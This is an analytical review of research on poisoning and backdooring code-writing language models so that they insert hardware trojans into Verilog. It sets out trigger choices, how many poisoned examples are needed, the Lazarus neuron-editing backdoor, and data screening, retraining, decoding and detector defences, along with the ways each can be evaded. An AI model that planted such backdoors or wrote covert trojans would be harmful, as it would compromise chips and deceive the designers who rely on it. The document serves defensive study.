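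When asked for a four-bit adder, the clean model wrote a look-ahead adder. The poisoned model wrote a ripple-carry adder when the request contained the trigger word. Correct versions of the two adders give the same sum for all 256 pairs of inputs, so an exhaustive test can't distinguish them, and a formal tool would prove them equivalent.

One weakness of the published example is that the clean model's adder adds incorrectly. As printed, it shifts the carries one position too far and returns 4 for 1 + 1, so a functional test would reject it.

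A timing report could expose the slow adder, and the designer or agent will replace it if it makes the chip miss its target clock speed. If the chip still meets its target, the slower adder may do little harm. The attack works best when nobody knows how fast the design ought to be, because the designer then accepts a lower clock speed as the best available. Even a reviewer who noticed the adder would have little reason to suspect an attack, because engineers also choose ripple-carry adders to save space.

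### What a benchmark shows

Mankali and colleagues ran their poisoned models on VerilogEval, a standard benchmark of 156 problems that checks whether generated Verilog works. The model with the module-name trigger scored 97% as high as the clean model, and the one with the signal-name trigger scored 95% as high. A designer who downloads a poisoned model may have no clean version to compare it with.

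Mankali and colleagues conclude that VerilogEval failed to detect the malicious code. The benchmark had little chance of detecting it, because a backdoor activates only when a prompt contains the trigger, and VerilogEval's problems include few unusual words. The near-identical scores therefore show that poisoning did little damage to the model's ordinary work, but not whether the tests would have caught malicious code if the model had written it.

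Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*. They poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data for three models of about seven billion parameters each, using a trigger word of the kind in *RTL-Breaker*, and then added the word to every problem in two benchmarks. The models wrote the attacker's code 82–98% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. The inserted code had little effect on VerilogEval scores. The poisoned models solved 35%, 40% and 46% of the triggered problems, while clean versions solved 35%, 42% and 42% of the original ones.

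The attacker's code in this experiment was a register that copies one of the module's inputs and affects no output. The researchers suggest that it could leak information through a side channel, but they didn't build or measure such a leak. An ordinary lint tool can also warn about a register that nothing reads. The result is good evidence that a backdoored model can add code that passes functional tests, but weaker evidence that the code would be useful to an attacker.

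Filtering the training data also has drawbacks. Mankali and colleagues considered removing every comment, since comments can carry triggers. Training without comments cut the model's score by a factor of 1.62, so a model that solved 40% of problems would solve about 25%. Comments probably help a model connect plain-English descriptions with code. Removing them would still leave the other four kinds of trigger in place.

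### Heavier poisoning

Later studies have measured attack success mainly as a baseline for defences. Their main experiments found rates of 68–100% for poisoned models with no defence. Their attacks were often less subtle than the original. For *RTLGuard*, 8,000 of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples contained trojans, and the resulting models wrote much worse Verilog. One fell from 32% to 19% on VerilogEval, and CodeV-R1, a specialised hardware model, fell from 57% to 29%. A company that compared models before choosing one would probably reject these.

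The *SafeTune* experiments used trojans from only five kinds of design: AES and RSA encryption blocks, a small processor, a serial port and a memory. The researchers used ChatGPT to expand 70 initial trojans to 2,500 samples, then drew both the training and test sets from these. The two models they attacked reached 94% and 96%. Since the test designs came from the same five families as the training data, these rates may partly reflect how well the models remembered familiar trojans. They don't show that a model would add a working trojan to a type of circuit missing from the poisoned examples.

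Yang and colleagues' simple register appeared in answers to a wide range of benchmark problems. An attacker probably faces a trade-off, because a generic change fits many designs but does little, while a change that opens a particular lock or leaks a particular key has to fit the design around it.

There is little research on related kinds of code. In *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, An, Liu and colleagues used six patterns of malicious logic to attack models that write programs for factory machinery controllers. They describe this as the first stealthy backdoor attack of its kind.

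### How many poisoned examples are enough?

If an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the training data, poisoning gets harder as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed percentage is needed, in the largest experiments of their kind at the time. They trained 72 models from scratch, including three runs of each setting. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and each was trained on an amount of text suited to its size. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

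The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attack had needed 0.1% of that data, as earlier work assumed, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

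Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the hardware attacks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The models also behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger. The hardware studies don't seem to report an equivalent test, so it is unclear how often their models write malicious code by mistake. Frequent mistakes would help a defender notice the attack.

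None of the hardware studies tests whether the near-constant number of poisoned examples holds for Verilog. Yang and colleagues came closest, by poisoning different shares of a fine-tuning set of about 12,000 examples. Averaged over three kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded 46% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and 97% with 10%. But the dataset stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the share, from about 120 to about 1,200.

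The difference matters for large collections. In that experiment, poisoning 5% of the data, or about 600 examples, gave a success rate of 92%. In a collection of 1.2 million, the same 600 would make up 0.05%. They would still work if success depends on the number of poisoned examples, but might have no effect if it depends on the percentage. Researchers could test this by keeping the poisoned hardware examples fixed and varying the clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did.

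The number may well differ for hardware, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, whereas a trojan has to compile and fit into a working circuit. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. However, larger models may be easier to attack. Yang and colleagues found that average attack success rose from 79% to 94% as models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

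The largest model poisoned in the hardware studies has 14 billion parameters. Many of the chip-design agents with published results run on much larger commercial models, which none of those studies tried to poison. Souly and colleagues poisoned a commercial model, GPT-3.5-turbo, but only by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's public interface on data they chose themselves. To poison the version that every customer uses, an outside attacker would probably have to plant examples in the web text used for early training, and the backdoor would have to survive the training that follows. Souly and colleagues didn't show that their attacks survive this process, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The results so far apply most directly to small open models that a company fine-tunes itself or downloads from someone else.

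### The designer has to use the trigger

An attacker who poisons a public dataset can't choose what designers will type, so the trigger must be rare enough to keep the backdoor hidden in normal use but likely to be used by the intended victim. In *RTL-Breaker*, the attacker looks for wording likely to appear only in the targeted design, which requires some knowledge of the target. Yang and colleagues expect attackers to prefer words about style or quality to words that specify what the circuit does, partly because attackers can't predict which combination of functions a victim will request.

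Two of the trigger words that Mankali and colleagues used were "secure" and "robust", both rare in the Verilog collection they examined. A careful designer has good reason to type "secure", because in HardSecBench a general reminder about security led several of the stronger models to add protections that they otherwise left out. If the model has been poisoned, the same reminder could cause it to insert a trojan.

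Attackers may not need designers to type an unusual word to trigger a backdoor. *RTL-Breaker* includes a syntax trigger, and *Poison with Style* uses the code's formatting as the trigger. Many programmers have tools that format their code automatically, so they would set off the backdoor unintentionally. The poisoned models wrote vulnerable software 95% of the time, and their normal performance barely changed. Nobody seems to have tried a formatting trigger on Verilog.

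Agents give a trigger more chances to appear. Suppose one request in a hundred contains the trigger. A designer who asks for a single module has a 1% chance of setting it off, but an agent that sends 100 separate requests for the parts of a chip has a 63% chance of setting it off at least once. The agent may also write many of those requests itself, so the designer may never see them.

The agent loop could also remove the flaw, because a revision after a failed simulation may delete the malicious part. None of these studies ran a poisoned model inside an agent that tests and repairs its own designs. Such an experiment would have to consider which model writes the tests, because an agent that uses one model for everything would have the poisoned model check its own work.

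### Is there a known real case?

None of these studies reports a real attack of this kind on hardware code. A 2026 review of the field by Knechtel and colleagues mentions no incident either, and its only example of a backdoor is *RTL-Breaker*. All three reviewers also worked on *RTL-Breaker*, so they would have had reason to cite a real attack. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that no attack has happened. A company that found a flaw in model-written code could easily take it for an ordinary mistake, and would struggle to trace it to a few examples in a dataset it may never have seen.

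## Can a poisoned model be detected or made safe?

A company's options for dealing with a suspected backdoor depend on what it can access. If it fine-tunes a model itself, it can screen the training data. If it downloads a finished model, it can retrain or inspect the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Otherwise, apart from inspecting the code that comes back, it can only change the requests it sends or control how the model picks its words. Researchers have built a defence for Verilog models in each of these cases, but none stopped the attack on every model.

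### Screening the training data

In SafeTune, Rezakhani and colleagues screen pairs of requests and code before fine-tuning. They assume that the defender has the whole collection, but no trusted examples and no way to simulate the designs. The screening has two parts:

1. A program converts each request into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and a small classifier uses the list to estimate how risky the request is. A language model also writes several paraphrases of the request, and SafeTune keeps the one with the lowest risk score.
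2. Another program converts the code into a graph of how data flows between signals. A neural network trained on known trojans estimates how likely the graph is to contain one, and SafeTune discards the pair if the estimate is above a threshold.

The risk classifier learned from scores based on clues such as trojan-related terms, suspicious numbers and phrases that resemble triggers. It may therefore miss an innocent-looking trigger, such as the word "secure" in *RTL-Breaker*.

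Rezakhani and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 pairs each and tested them with 125 triggered requests. Separately, they tried having ChatGPT rewrite each request before it reached the finished model. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 96 |
| Screening the data | 91 | 94 |
| Rewriting the requests | 37 | 40 |
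| Both | 33 | 37 |

Screening did very little by itself. Rewriting helped much more, but not for every kind of circuit. When asked for a small processor, the Qwen model wrote a trojan 80% of the time with or without rewriting. It had probably learned to associate the trojan with the type of circuit, so changing the other words in the request made no difference.

Rezakhani and colleagues don't report how many poisoned pairs the screening caught or how many clean ones it discarded. To show that it does little harm, they report VerilogEval scores, which stayed at 37.1% for one model and fell from 32.6% to 32.0% for the other. But VerilogEval is a set of short exercises, so its scores wouldn't reveal whether the screening had discarded a whole class of unusual designs. This could happen because the clean examples came from a general collection, while all the trojans came from five kinds of design,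 including AES blocks. The network could have scored well by learning to recognise an AES block instead of a trojan.

A screen for poisoned training data also has to catch nearly all of it. If 250 poisoned examples are enough to compromise a Verilog model, as they were in Souly and colleagues' tests on general text, an attacker who plants 2,500 could still succeed after the screen removes 90% of them.

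### Retraining the model with a clean teacher

RTLGuard is for a company that has a suspect model but not the data behind it. Rezakhani and colleagues assume that the company also has a small set of trusted requests and code (5,000 pairs in the experiments). The method works as follows:

1. The company fine-tunes a small clean model, the teacher, on the trusted pairs and then freezes it.
2. It adds a small set of new adjustable weights to the suspect model, the student, and leaves the original weights unchanged.
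3. Both models process the same trusted pairs. Training adjusts the new weights to reduce a combined penalty.
4. The company discards the teacher and uses the student.

The penalty is

L = L_code + 0.9 · L_output + 0.03 · L_internal

L_code is the ordinary fine-tuning penalty, applied to the trusted code. L_output measures how much the student's next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's. L_internal compares the two models' internal activity just before they choose a token. The trusted pairs don't need to contain the trigger. Pulling the student towards the teacher's general behaviour is meant to also weaken whatever the poison taught it.

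The table shows each student's results, in percent, with the teacher that reduced attacks most for that student. Quality is the share of VerilogEval problems solved.

| Student | Attack success, poisoned | Attack success, after RTLGuard | Quality, before poisoning | Quality, poisoned | Quality, after RTLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 91 | 16 | 32 | 19 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 94 | 18 | 42 | 18 | 44 |
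| CodeLlama-13B | 93 | 18 | 36 | 21 | 40 |
| CodeV-R1 | 68 | 16 | 57 | 29 | 31 |

Three of the students ended up better at Verilog than before the poisoning, probably because the trusted pairs taught them more of it. Smaller teachers were less effective. With a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, attacks on the smaller Qwen model still succeeded 32% of the time.

Much of the improvement came from the trusted data alone. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model on the trusted pairs without a teacher reduced attack success from 91% to 30%, and adding the teacher reduced it to 16%. The teacher made more difference to quality, raising it from 31% to 46%. Clean training doesn't always work this well. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which backdoors survived safety training.

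RTLGuard is most useful when the suspect model writes much better Verilog than the clean teacher, because a company with an equally good clean model could use that instead. CodeV-R1 is the clearest example of such a model, but RTLGuard recovered little of its advantage. The repaired version solved 31% of the problems, about the same as the smaller Qwen model before any hardware training. Most of the damage came from the unusually heavy poisoning, and the experiments don't show how much quality RTLGuard would preserve after a lighter attack.

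The remaining attack rate is also too high for an agent that sends many requests. If each triggered request has a 16% chance of producing a trojan, ten such requests have an 83% chance of producing at least one.

Some of the remaining 16% may not be trojans. Another language model judged whether each answer contained one, and the researchers don't report how often it flagged answers from a model that had never been poisoned. Most of the remaining cases changed what the circuit computes, which ordinary bugs also do. However, a judge from a different model family gave the same rate on a second set of requests, and manual inspection agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time.

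### Running the model on two versions of the request

Some defences change the request instead of the model's weights. Yang and colleagues tried three of these before testing their own method, Semantic Consensus Decoding. One had GPT-5 rewrite the request, another translated it into Chinese and back, and a third deleted the words that were least predictable to a language model. On VerilogEval, rewriting worked best, reducing the attack's success rate from 89% to 24%. But when the trigger was the word "security", the attack still succeeded about half the time. GPT-5 may replace "security" with "secure" or "safe", and a poisoned model can respond to those words too.

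Semantic Consensus Decoding works on each token as the model writes:

1. A small model, the extractor, reduces the request to its functional requirements. For example, it shortens "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" to "8-bit synchronous counter".
2. The code-writing model runs twice, once on the full request and once on the shortened one. Each run gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.
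3. The system measures how much the two sets of scores differ.
4. It combines them, giving the full request less influence the more they differ. The model chooses the next token from the combined scores, and the process repeats.

Let fᵢ be the score of token i with the full request, kᵢ its score with the functional requirements only, and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The difference and the combined score are

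D = √( (1/V) · Σ (fᵢ − kᵢ)² )

sᵢ = kᵢ + e^(−βD) · (fᵢ − kᵢ)

The number β sets how strict the defence is, and Yang and colleagues use 1.5. If the two runs agree, D is near zero and the factor e^(−βD) is near one, so the model behaves as usual. If they disagree strongly, the factor is near zero, and the model chooses the token based on the shortened request.

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens: `endmodule`, which correctly finishes the design, and `reg`, which begins the attacker's extra register. The request contains the trigger, so the two runs disagree:

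| Scores from | `endmodule` | `reg` | Probability of `reg` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full request | 3 | 5 | 88% |
| Functional requirements only | 5 | 3 | 12% |
| Combined | 4.9 | 3.1 | 14% |

Each score changes by 2, so D = 2 and the factor is e^(−3), or about 0.05, which leaves about 5% of the trigger's effect. A harmless word might change the scores from 5 and 3 to 5.1 and 2.9. Then D = 0.1, the factor is 0.86, and most of the word's effect remains.

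Yang and colleagues tested the defence on three models with three kinds of trigger. It cut average attack success from 89% to 2.16% on VerilogEval and from 93% to 1.39% on a second benchmark, ResBench. The ResBench result includes one model with a stricter β than the default, and with β at 1.5 for all three models the average was 2.57%. When they poisoned 10% of the training data instead of 5%, the defence still kept attack success to 4.7%.

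The method didn't reduce functional pass rates on average. CodeLlama's rate on VerilogEval rose from 35% to 44%, but the figures reported for it with the defence aren't consistent with a benchmark of 156 problems. They are consistent with 132 problems for one trigger and 84 for the other two, so the gain may come from scoring a different set of problems.

The right value of β varies by model. At 0.5, the defence stopped every attack on DeepSeek-Coder but hardly any on CodeLlama. Yang and colleagues chose 1.5 after seeing results on the same benchmarks. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't run this comparison to check whether 1.5 is strict enough for its own model. The method also needs the scores for every token, so it best suits models that a company runs itself.

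### Triggers that look like requirements

Semantic Consensus Decoding works only if the extractor removes the trigger, so it depends on Yang and colleagues' assumption that attackers prefer triggers made of words about style or quality. They argue that attackers would struggle to predict which functional requirements a victim will ask for, and that a trigger that changes one, such as the width of a counter, risks failing a testbench. A combination of requirements rare enough to avoid accidental activation may also be too rare for the model to learn.

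They also argue that the poisoned models' steady benchmark scores support this assumption, but the scores would have been just as steady with a functional word as the trigger, because the attacker's register affects no output.

Yang and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the module header, which lists the inputs and outputs, and they include it in both runs. All three triggers in the experiments fit this assumption. They were a rare token, a sentence asking for correct code, and the word "security". But *RTL-Breaker* also used module names and signal names as triggers, and designers often put those in the header. A trigger there would affect both sets of scores equally, so D would stay small and the defence would do almost nothing.

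Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the extractor could disguise a trigger as a genuine requirement, but they didn't test such an attack. They did test an extreme defence that relies on the module header and ignores the written request. This eliminated the attacks they tested, but the functional pass rate fell from 46% to 17%, because different circuits, such as an adder and a multiplier, can have identical headers. They therefore describe their method as a first line of defence and recommend following it with testing, formal verification and trojan detection.

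They also prove that the trigger can never raise a token's score by more than 1/(βe), or about 0.25 when β is 1.5, because the factor shrinks as the shift grows. However, they assume that D is about as large as the shift. D averages over the whole vocabulary, so this is true only if the trigger changes most tokens' scores.

The defence may also remove useful security instructions. The extractor was trained to drop anything that functional tests don't check, including words such as "security". Security reminders made the stronger models' code safer in HardSecBench. The defence will suppress a reminder more strongly the more it changes the code, because the two runs will differ more. Yang and colleagues measured function but not security, so the size of this effect is unknown.

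### A backdoor made without training

These defences are meant for backdoors planted through poisoned training data. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* described a backdoor that an attacker plants by editing the weights directly, without any training.

The Lazarus attack, described by Zeng, Severi and colleagues in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), uses a model's dormant neurons. Neurons are small units that each respond to some pattern in the input, and dormant ones stay near zero on almost any input. An attacker can rewrite a dormant neuron so that it responds to a trigger and forces the model to write one particular token. A chain of these neurons, about one per token, produces a command. In an eight-billion-parameter model built for terminal work, the researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons. The model then wrote the attacker's command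 in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary ones. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, was harder to attack, with 51% success using 23 training examples and 84% using about 2,400.

The trigger can be ordinary text, such as a date in 2027 that appears in the agent's terminal. In the experiments, the models produced commands, not Verilog, and a trojan would probably need far more tokens than a command. But agents that design chips also run commands, so an attacker could use a command to change the design files.

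The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

The three Verilog defences would probably do little against such an edit, although nobody seems to have tested them against one. SafeTune would have no poisoned data to find. Semantic Consensus Decoding filters the design request, but this trigger can appear anywhere in what the agent reads. RTLGuard retrains the model on clean examples, which would barely activate the edited neurons, so it might leave them intact.

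### Scanning a model without the original

Zeng and colleagues also had AI agents build detectors that look for edited neurons without access to the original model. The detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. A company checking a few candidates could investigate every alarm, but this would be harder for a public library of models. If attackers had edited one model in 1,000, scanning 100,000 models would flag about 91 edited ones and 9,700 clean ones.

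These rates apply to edits made for the experiment. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, warns in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the rates don't establish how well detection works against an attacker who designs around the scanner.

Microsoft announced a scanner for poisoned models in February 2026. It looks for unusual internal patterns and signs that a model has memorised poisoned examples, and works without prior knowledge of the trigger. According to AI News (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. It also recovered working triggers for most of the models poisoned to write vulnerable code, the closest of these tests to the hardware attacks. There seems to be no published test on Verilog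 models.

### Comparing a model with its original

If the company has the original weights, it can subtract them from the weights it received. A Lazarus edit then shows up as large changes to a few neurons, while legitimate fine-tuning makes small changes almost everywhere. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises companies to make this comparison before they deploy a model and after every update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says that reliable detection requires the comparison and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

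The comparison is much less useful against the attacks in *RTL-Breaker*, because they poison the model through fine-tuning, which changes the weights even when the training data is clean. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) compares a clean model with a copy given a little extra training on poisoned data, and finds small differences spread across all the weights. The researchers also gave models from leading AI companies the weights as plain text and asked them to find the malicious model without running anything. In all ten runs, OpenAI's Astra picked out a model poisoned during its original training. For the copy poisoned afterwards, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early. The AI companies' models could often tell which model was suspicious, but not what it did.

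A company therefore needs to know where a model came from as well as what has changed. Microsoft plans to add cryptographic signatures and checks on a model's origin to Foundry, its platform for AI models, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026). A signature shows that the file is the one the supplier released, so it would expose a Lazarus edit made later in storage. But it wouldn't expose poisoned examples in the supplier's training data, because the supplier would unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

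## How reliably can trojans be detected in chip code?

A company that can't determine where its model came from can still examine the code the model writes. Engineers were searching chip designs for trojans years before language models began writing them, mainly because companies buy design blocks from suppliers they can't fully trust. Unlike a search for ordinary security bugs, which often finds a missing protection, a search for trojans looks for extra logic that doesn't belong in the design.

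### Signals that almost never matter

A trojan trigger has to stay inactive during testing, so it usually contains logic whose inputs hardly ever affect its output. FANCI, a tool from 2013, measures this. For each input to a piece of logic, it estimates a control value:

control value = (settings of the other inputs at which flipping this one changes the output) / (all settings of the other inputs)

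FANCI calculates how often flipping one input of a circuit changes its output, across all settings of the other inputs. This fraction, called the control value, is 1 for an exclusive or and 1/2 for a two-input AND gate. For a circuit that compares a 32-bit input with one fixed value, it is 1/2^31, because a single bit matters only when the other 31 already match. FANCI flags wires with values close to zero. VeriTrust, from the same year, flags inputs that never affected the result during the design's own tests.

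Neither tool requires knowing the trigger value. But a harmless block that responds to one particular 32-bit address has the same tiny control value as a trigger, so an engineer has to check the flagged wires by hand. A determined attacker can also get past both tools, as *DeTrust* showed in 2014. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods along with tools that generate test inputs aimed at rarely active signals. These inputs make a test more likely to activate a trigger but can't guarantee it.

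### Why a new design has no trusted reference

The most direct method is to compare the suspect design with a clean copy, called a golden reference. If a supplier delivers a block and someone alters it afterwards, a formal tool can compare the two versions and find any difference in behaviour. Contest entrants can do the same with OpenTitan, because the original is public.

When an agent has just written a module, there is no clean copy to compare it with. The only earlier description is the specification, which is ordinary text that a formal tool can't compare with a circuit. A company could have a different model write a second version, but two correct designs often take different numbers of clock cycles or arrange their internal registers differently, so a cycle-by-cycle comparison would report many harmless differences. If both models were trained on the same public code, they might also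 have learned from the same poisoned examples.

Some designs can be checked against a partial reference. The AES standard defines an AES block's correct output for every key and message, and Design Conductor's agent could compare its processor with Spike. These comparisons cover only the outputs that the reference describes. Unless a formal tool makes them, they also cover only the inputs that someone tries.

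Formal checks need a property that the payload would violate, but they don't need a trojan-free copy of the design. For a trojan that leaks a key, that property can be noninterference, which here means that the key must not affect any observable output except the encrypted message. For a trojan that corrupts a result, the property has to define the correct result, and a full set of such properties is effectively a second description of the design. Some formal checks are also slow. In a comparison compiled by Faruque and colleagues, one method based on information flow took about 293 seconds per design, while most of the machine-learning detectors took less than two.

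### Classifiers trained on circuit graphs

Machine-learning detectors are trained on examples to recognise trojans. Many first convert the design into a graph, with a node for each signal or gate and a line for each connection. A graph neural network gives every node a list of numbers, then repeatedly mixes each node's list with those of its neighbours. After three rounds, a node's list reflects the nodes up to three connections away. The network combines the lists into a summary of the whole circuit, which a classifier uses to label the circuit clean or trojaned.

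GNN4TJ, a detector of this kind from 2021, had a published precision (the share of alarms that are real) of 92% and a recall (the share of trojans found) of 97%. But such scores have not carried over well to new designs. *TrojanLoC* reports that on its own collection of trojans, GNN4TJ had a precision of 66% and a recall of 20%, and couldn't process 14% of the designs. The paper doesn't describe retraining GNN4TJ on that collection, which might have narrowed the gap.

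### Language models that read the code

A language model can read RTL code as it stands, including signal names and layout, which a graph mostly discards. In TrojanWhisper, Faruque and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 on 14 trojans from their earlier GHOST experiment. The method had three parts:

1. A model compared clean and trojaned designs from Trust-Hub and drew up a list of typical signs, such as suspicious counters, unusual comparisons and modified output logic.
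2. The model under test received a design with this list and examples of each type of trojan. It reported how many trojans it found, which lines formed the trigger and the payload, and what the trojan did.
3. To check that the models weren't relying on familiar code, another model rewrote each design. It replaced signal names with arbitrary letters, added redundant logic and restructured the state machines. The researchers used a simulator to confirm that the behaviour hadn't changed.

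The last two columns give Faruque and colleagues' measure of line coverage, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Code | Trojans found | False reports | Trigger lines | Payload lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 14 of 14 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | Rewritten | 12 of 14 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Original | 14 of 14 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Rewritten | 14 of 14 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
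| Llama 3.1 | Original | 14 of 14 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 | Rewritten | 12 of 14 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Line coverage here is the share of the lines a model flagged that belonged to the trigger or payload. Despite its name, it measures precision, so it doesn't show how many of the trojan's lines the model missed. About two-thirds of the lines GPT-4o flagged as payload in the original code were false positives. Triggers were easier to locate, probably because a comparison with an unusual constant stands out, while a payload can look like any other assignment.

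The perfect detection scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because every design in the test contained exactly one trojan. A model that always reported one trojan and pointed to the most unusual comparison in the file could score 14 out of 14 with no false reports. Faruque and colleagues argue that the clean lines within each design serve as negative examples. Those lines help test whether a model can locate a trojan, but not how often it would flag a clean design. In Mashnoor and colleagues' leak tests, GPT-4o flagged most of the clean designs when it read them whole.

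The designs are also small. Current models would probably locate payloads better than these three did.

PEARL, which University of Missouri researchers presented in 2025, also has a model read Verilog without a clean copy to compare it with. The model explains each verdict, and its prompt contains no examples, one example or a few. According to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached up to 97% accuracy on trojans that were new to it, and DeepSeek-V2 about 91%. The test designs came from Trust-Hub and from ISCAS, a set of standard circuits from the 1980s.

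A much simpler method did just as well in *Detecção de hardware trojans em descrições de hardware de código aberto* (Hayashi, 2026), which reports 97.26% accuracy from a decision tree that used only word counts, with less weight given to terms common across files. The two figures may come from different designs, but if word counts are enough to separate trojaned files from clean ones, the files probably differ in superficial ways that a careful attacker would avoid.

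### Seventeen thousand synthetic trojans

TrojanLoC addresses the shortage of examples by having GPT-4.1 write them. GPT-4.1 added a trojan of each of four types to each of about 4,000 working Verilog designs from public code and teaching materials, producing more than 17,000 trojaned designs with a label for every line. TrojanLoC then removes comments about trojans and replaces telltale signal names, so that a detector can't succeed by searching for keywords.

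TrojanLoC runs a module through a language model trained on hardware code, which produces a list of numbers for each token. It averages these lists, compresses the result to 128 numbers and passes it to a conventional classifier, which classifies the module as trojaned or clean. To classify a single line, it does the same with that line and its neighbours, together with the summary of the whole module. Adding one line on each side raised the line-level score for trojans from 0.81 to about 0.88.

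The table gives results for whole modules. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The last row gives calculated scores for a rule that flags every module, given that about 80% of the modules contain trojans.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1, trojans | F1, clean modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN4TJ | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| TrojanSAINT (graph of the netlist) | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
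| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| TrojanLoC, typical version | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Flag everything | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |

The scores for clean modules are more informative than the trojan F1 score, because a rule that flags every module gets a higher trojan F1 than TrojanSAINT. They also give a rough false-alarm rate for TrojanLoC. The test set has 4,407 modules, about 880 of them clean. The published precision and recall imply about 35 false alarms, or 4% of the clean modules (2% to 6%, given the rounding). GPT-4o's false-alarm rate is about the same by this calculation, so its lower score comes mainly from missing more trojans.

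TrojanLoC was less accurate at naming the type of trojan, with an F1 score of up to 0.84. It often confused trojans that change a result with trojans that stop the circuit or slow it down.

For individual lines, the F1 score was 0.88–0.89 for trojan lines and 0.96 for clean ones. These scores are possible together only if roughly a quarter of the test lines belong to trojans. A real trojan might take up a few lines out of thousands, as in the processor that Kokolakis and colleagues altered, and would be much harder to find. The developers also state that the true trojan lines consistently rank among the 3–5% most suspicious, but a quarter of the lines can't fit into 5% of them. An engineer who reads only the top few percent might find part of a trojan, which could be enough to start an investigation.

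The dataset may also have made the task easier. Each original design appears in up to five versions, and the developers don't report keeping all versions of a design on the same side of the train-test split, so the classifier could have seen nearly the same module in training. GPT-4.1 wrote every trojan, while the clean code came from other sources, so the classifier might partly have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's style. In a chip designed by an agent, a language model writes the clean code too, and a detector that relies on style could flag all of it or lose its main way of spotting trojans. Nobody seems to have tested TrojanLoC on clean modules written by a model.

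### A trojan planted and found by the same team

An alarm is more useful if a tool can confirm it. Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *VeriChat*, connected a chatbot for hardware security to open-source design tools and demonstrated it on an AES S-box, a small block that replaces one byte with another during encryption. They had hidden a trojan in the block that leaks a key through a status light, one bit per clock cycle, after three particular bytes arrive in order. In the demonstration, a user who supposedly knows nothing about the trojan uploads the file and asks for a security analysis. VeriChat then does the following:

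1. It checks the syntax and finds no errors.
2. It synthesises the design and finds seven one-bit storage elements that a plain S-box doesn't need. It also notes that the status light has no connection to the S-box's main work.
3. A language model writes a testbench that sends random bytes, then a sequence close to the trigger, then the trigger itself. The simulation shows the key leaking over eight cycles.
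4. The model writes a property that forbids the leak, and a formal tool reports a violation.

One of the seven storage elements is named `trojan_armed`, which is a strong clue that the code contains a trojan. TrojanLoC's developers removed such clues, but Saha and colleagues didn't. The tests in step 3 already contain the trigger bytes, which shows that the model had worked them out by reading the code. The simulation therefore only confirmed what the model already suspected, but it is still useful because it gives the engineer a run that shows the leak happening.

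The formal result is weaker. The tool found a violation after one step, but the three trigger bytes need at least three clock cycles to arrive, so it probably started with the trojan already active, in a state that the chip would never be in after a reset. VeriChat also needed three attempts to write a suitable property.

Random testing could have activated this trojan too. The chance of three specific bytes arriving in a row is 1 in 2^24, or about one in 17 million, so a simulation running 100,000 clock cycles a second would take about three minutes on average to produce them. The design would still have passed a testbench that checked only the S-box's output, because the leak doesn't affect that output.

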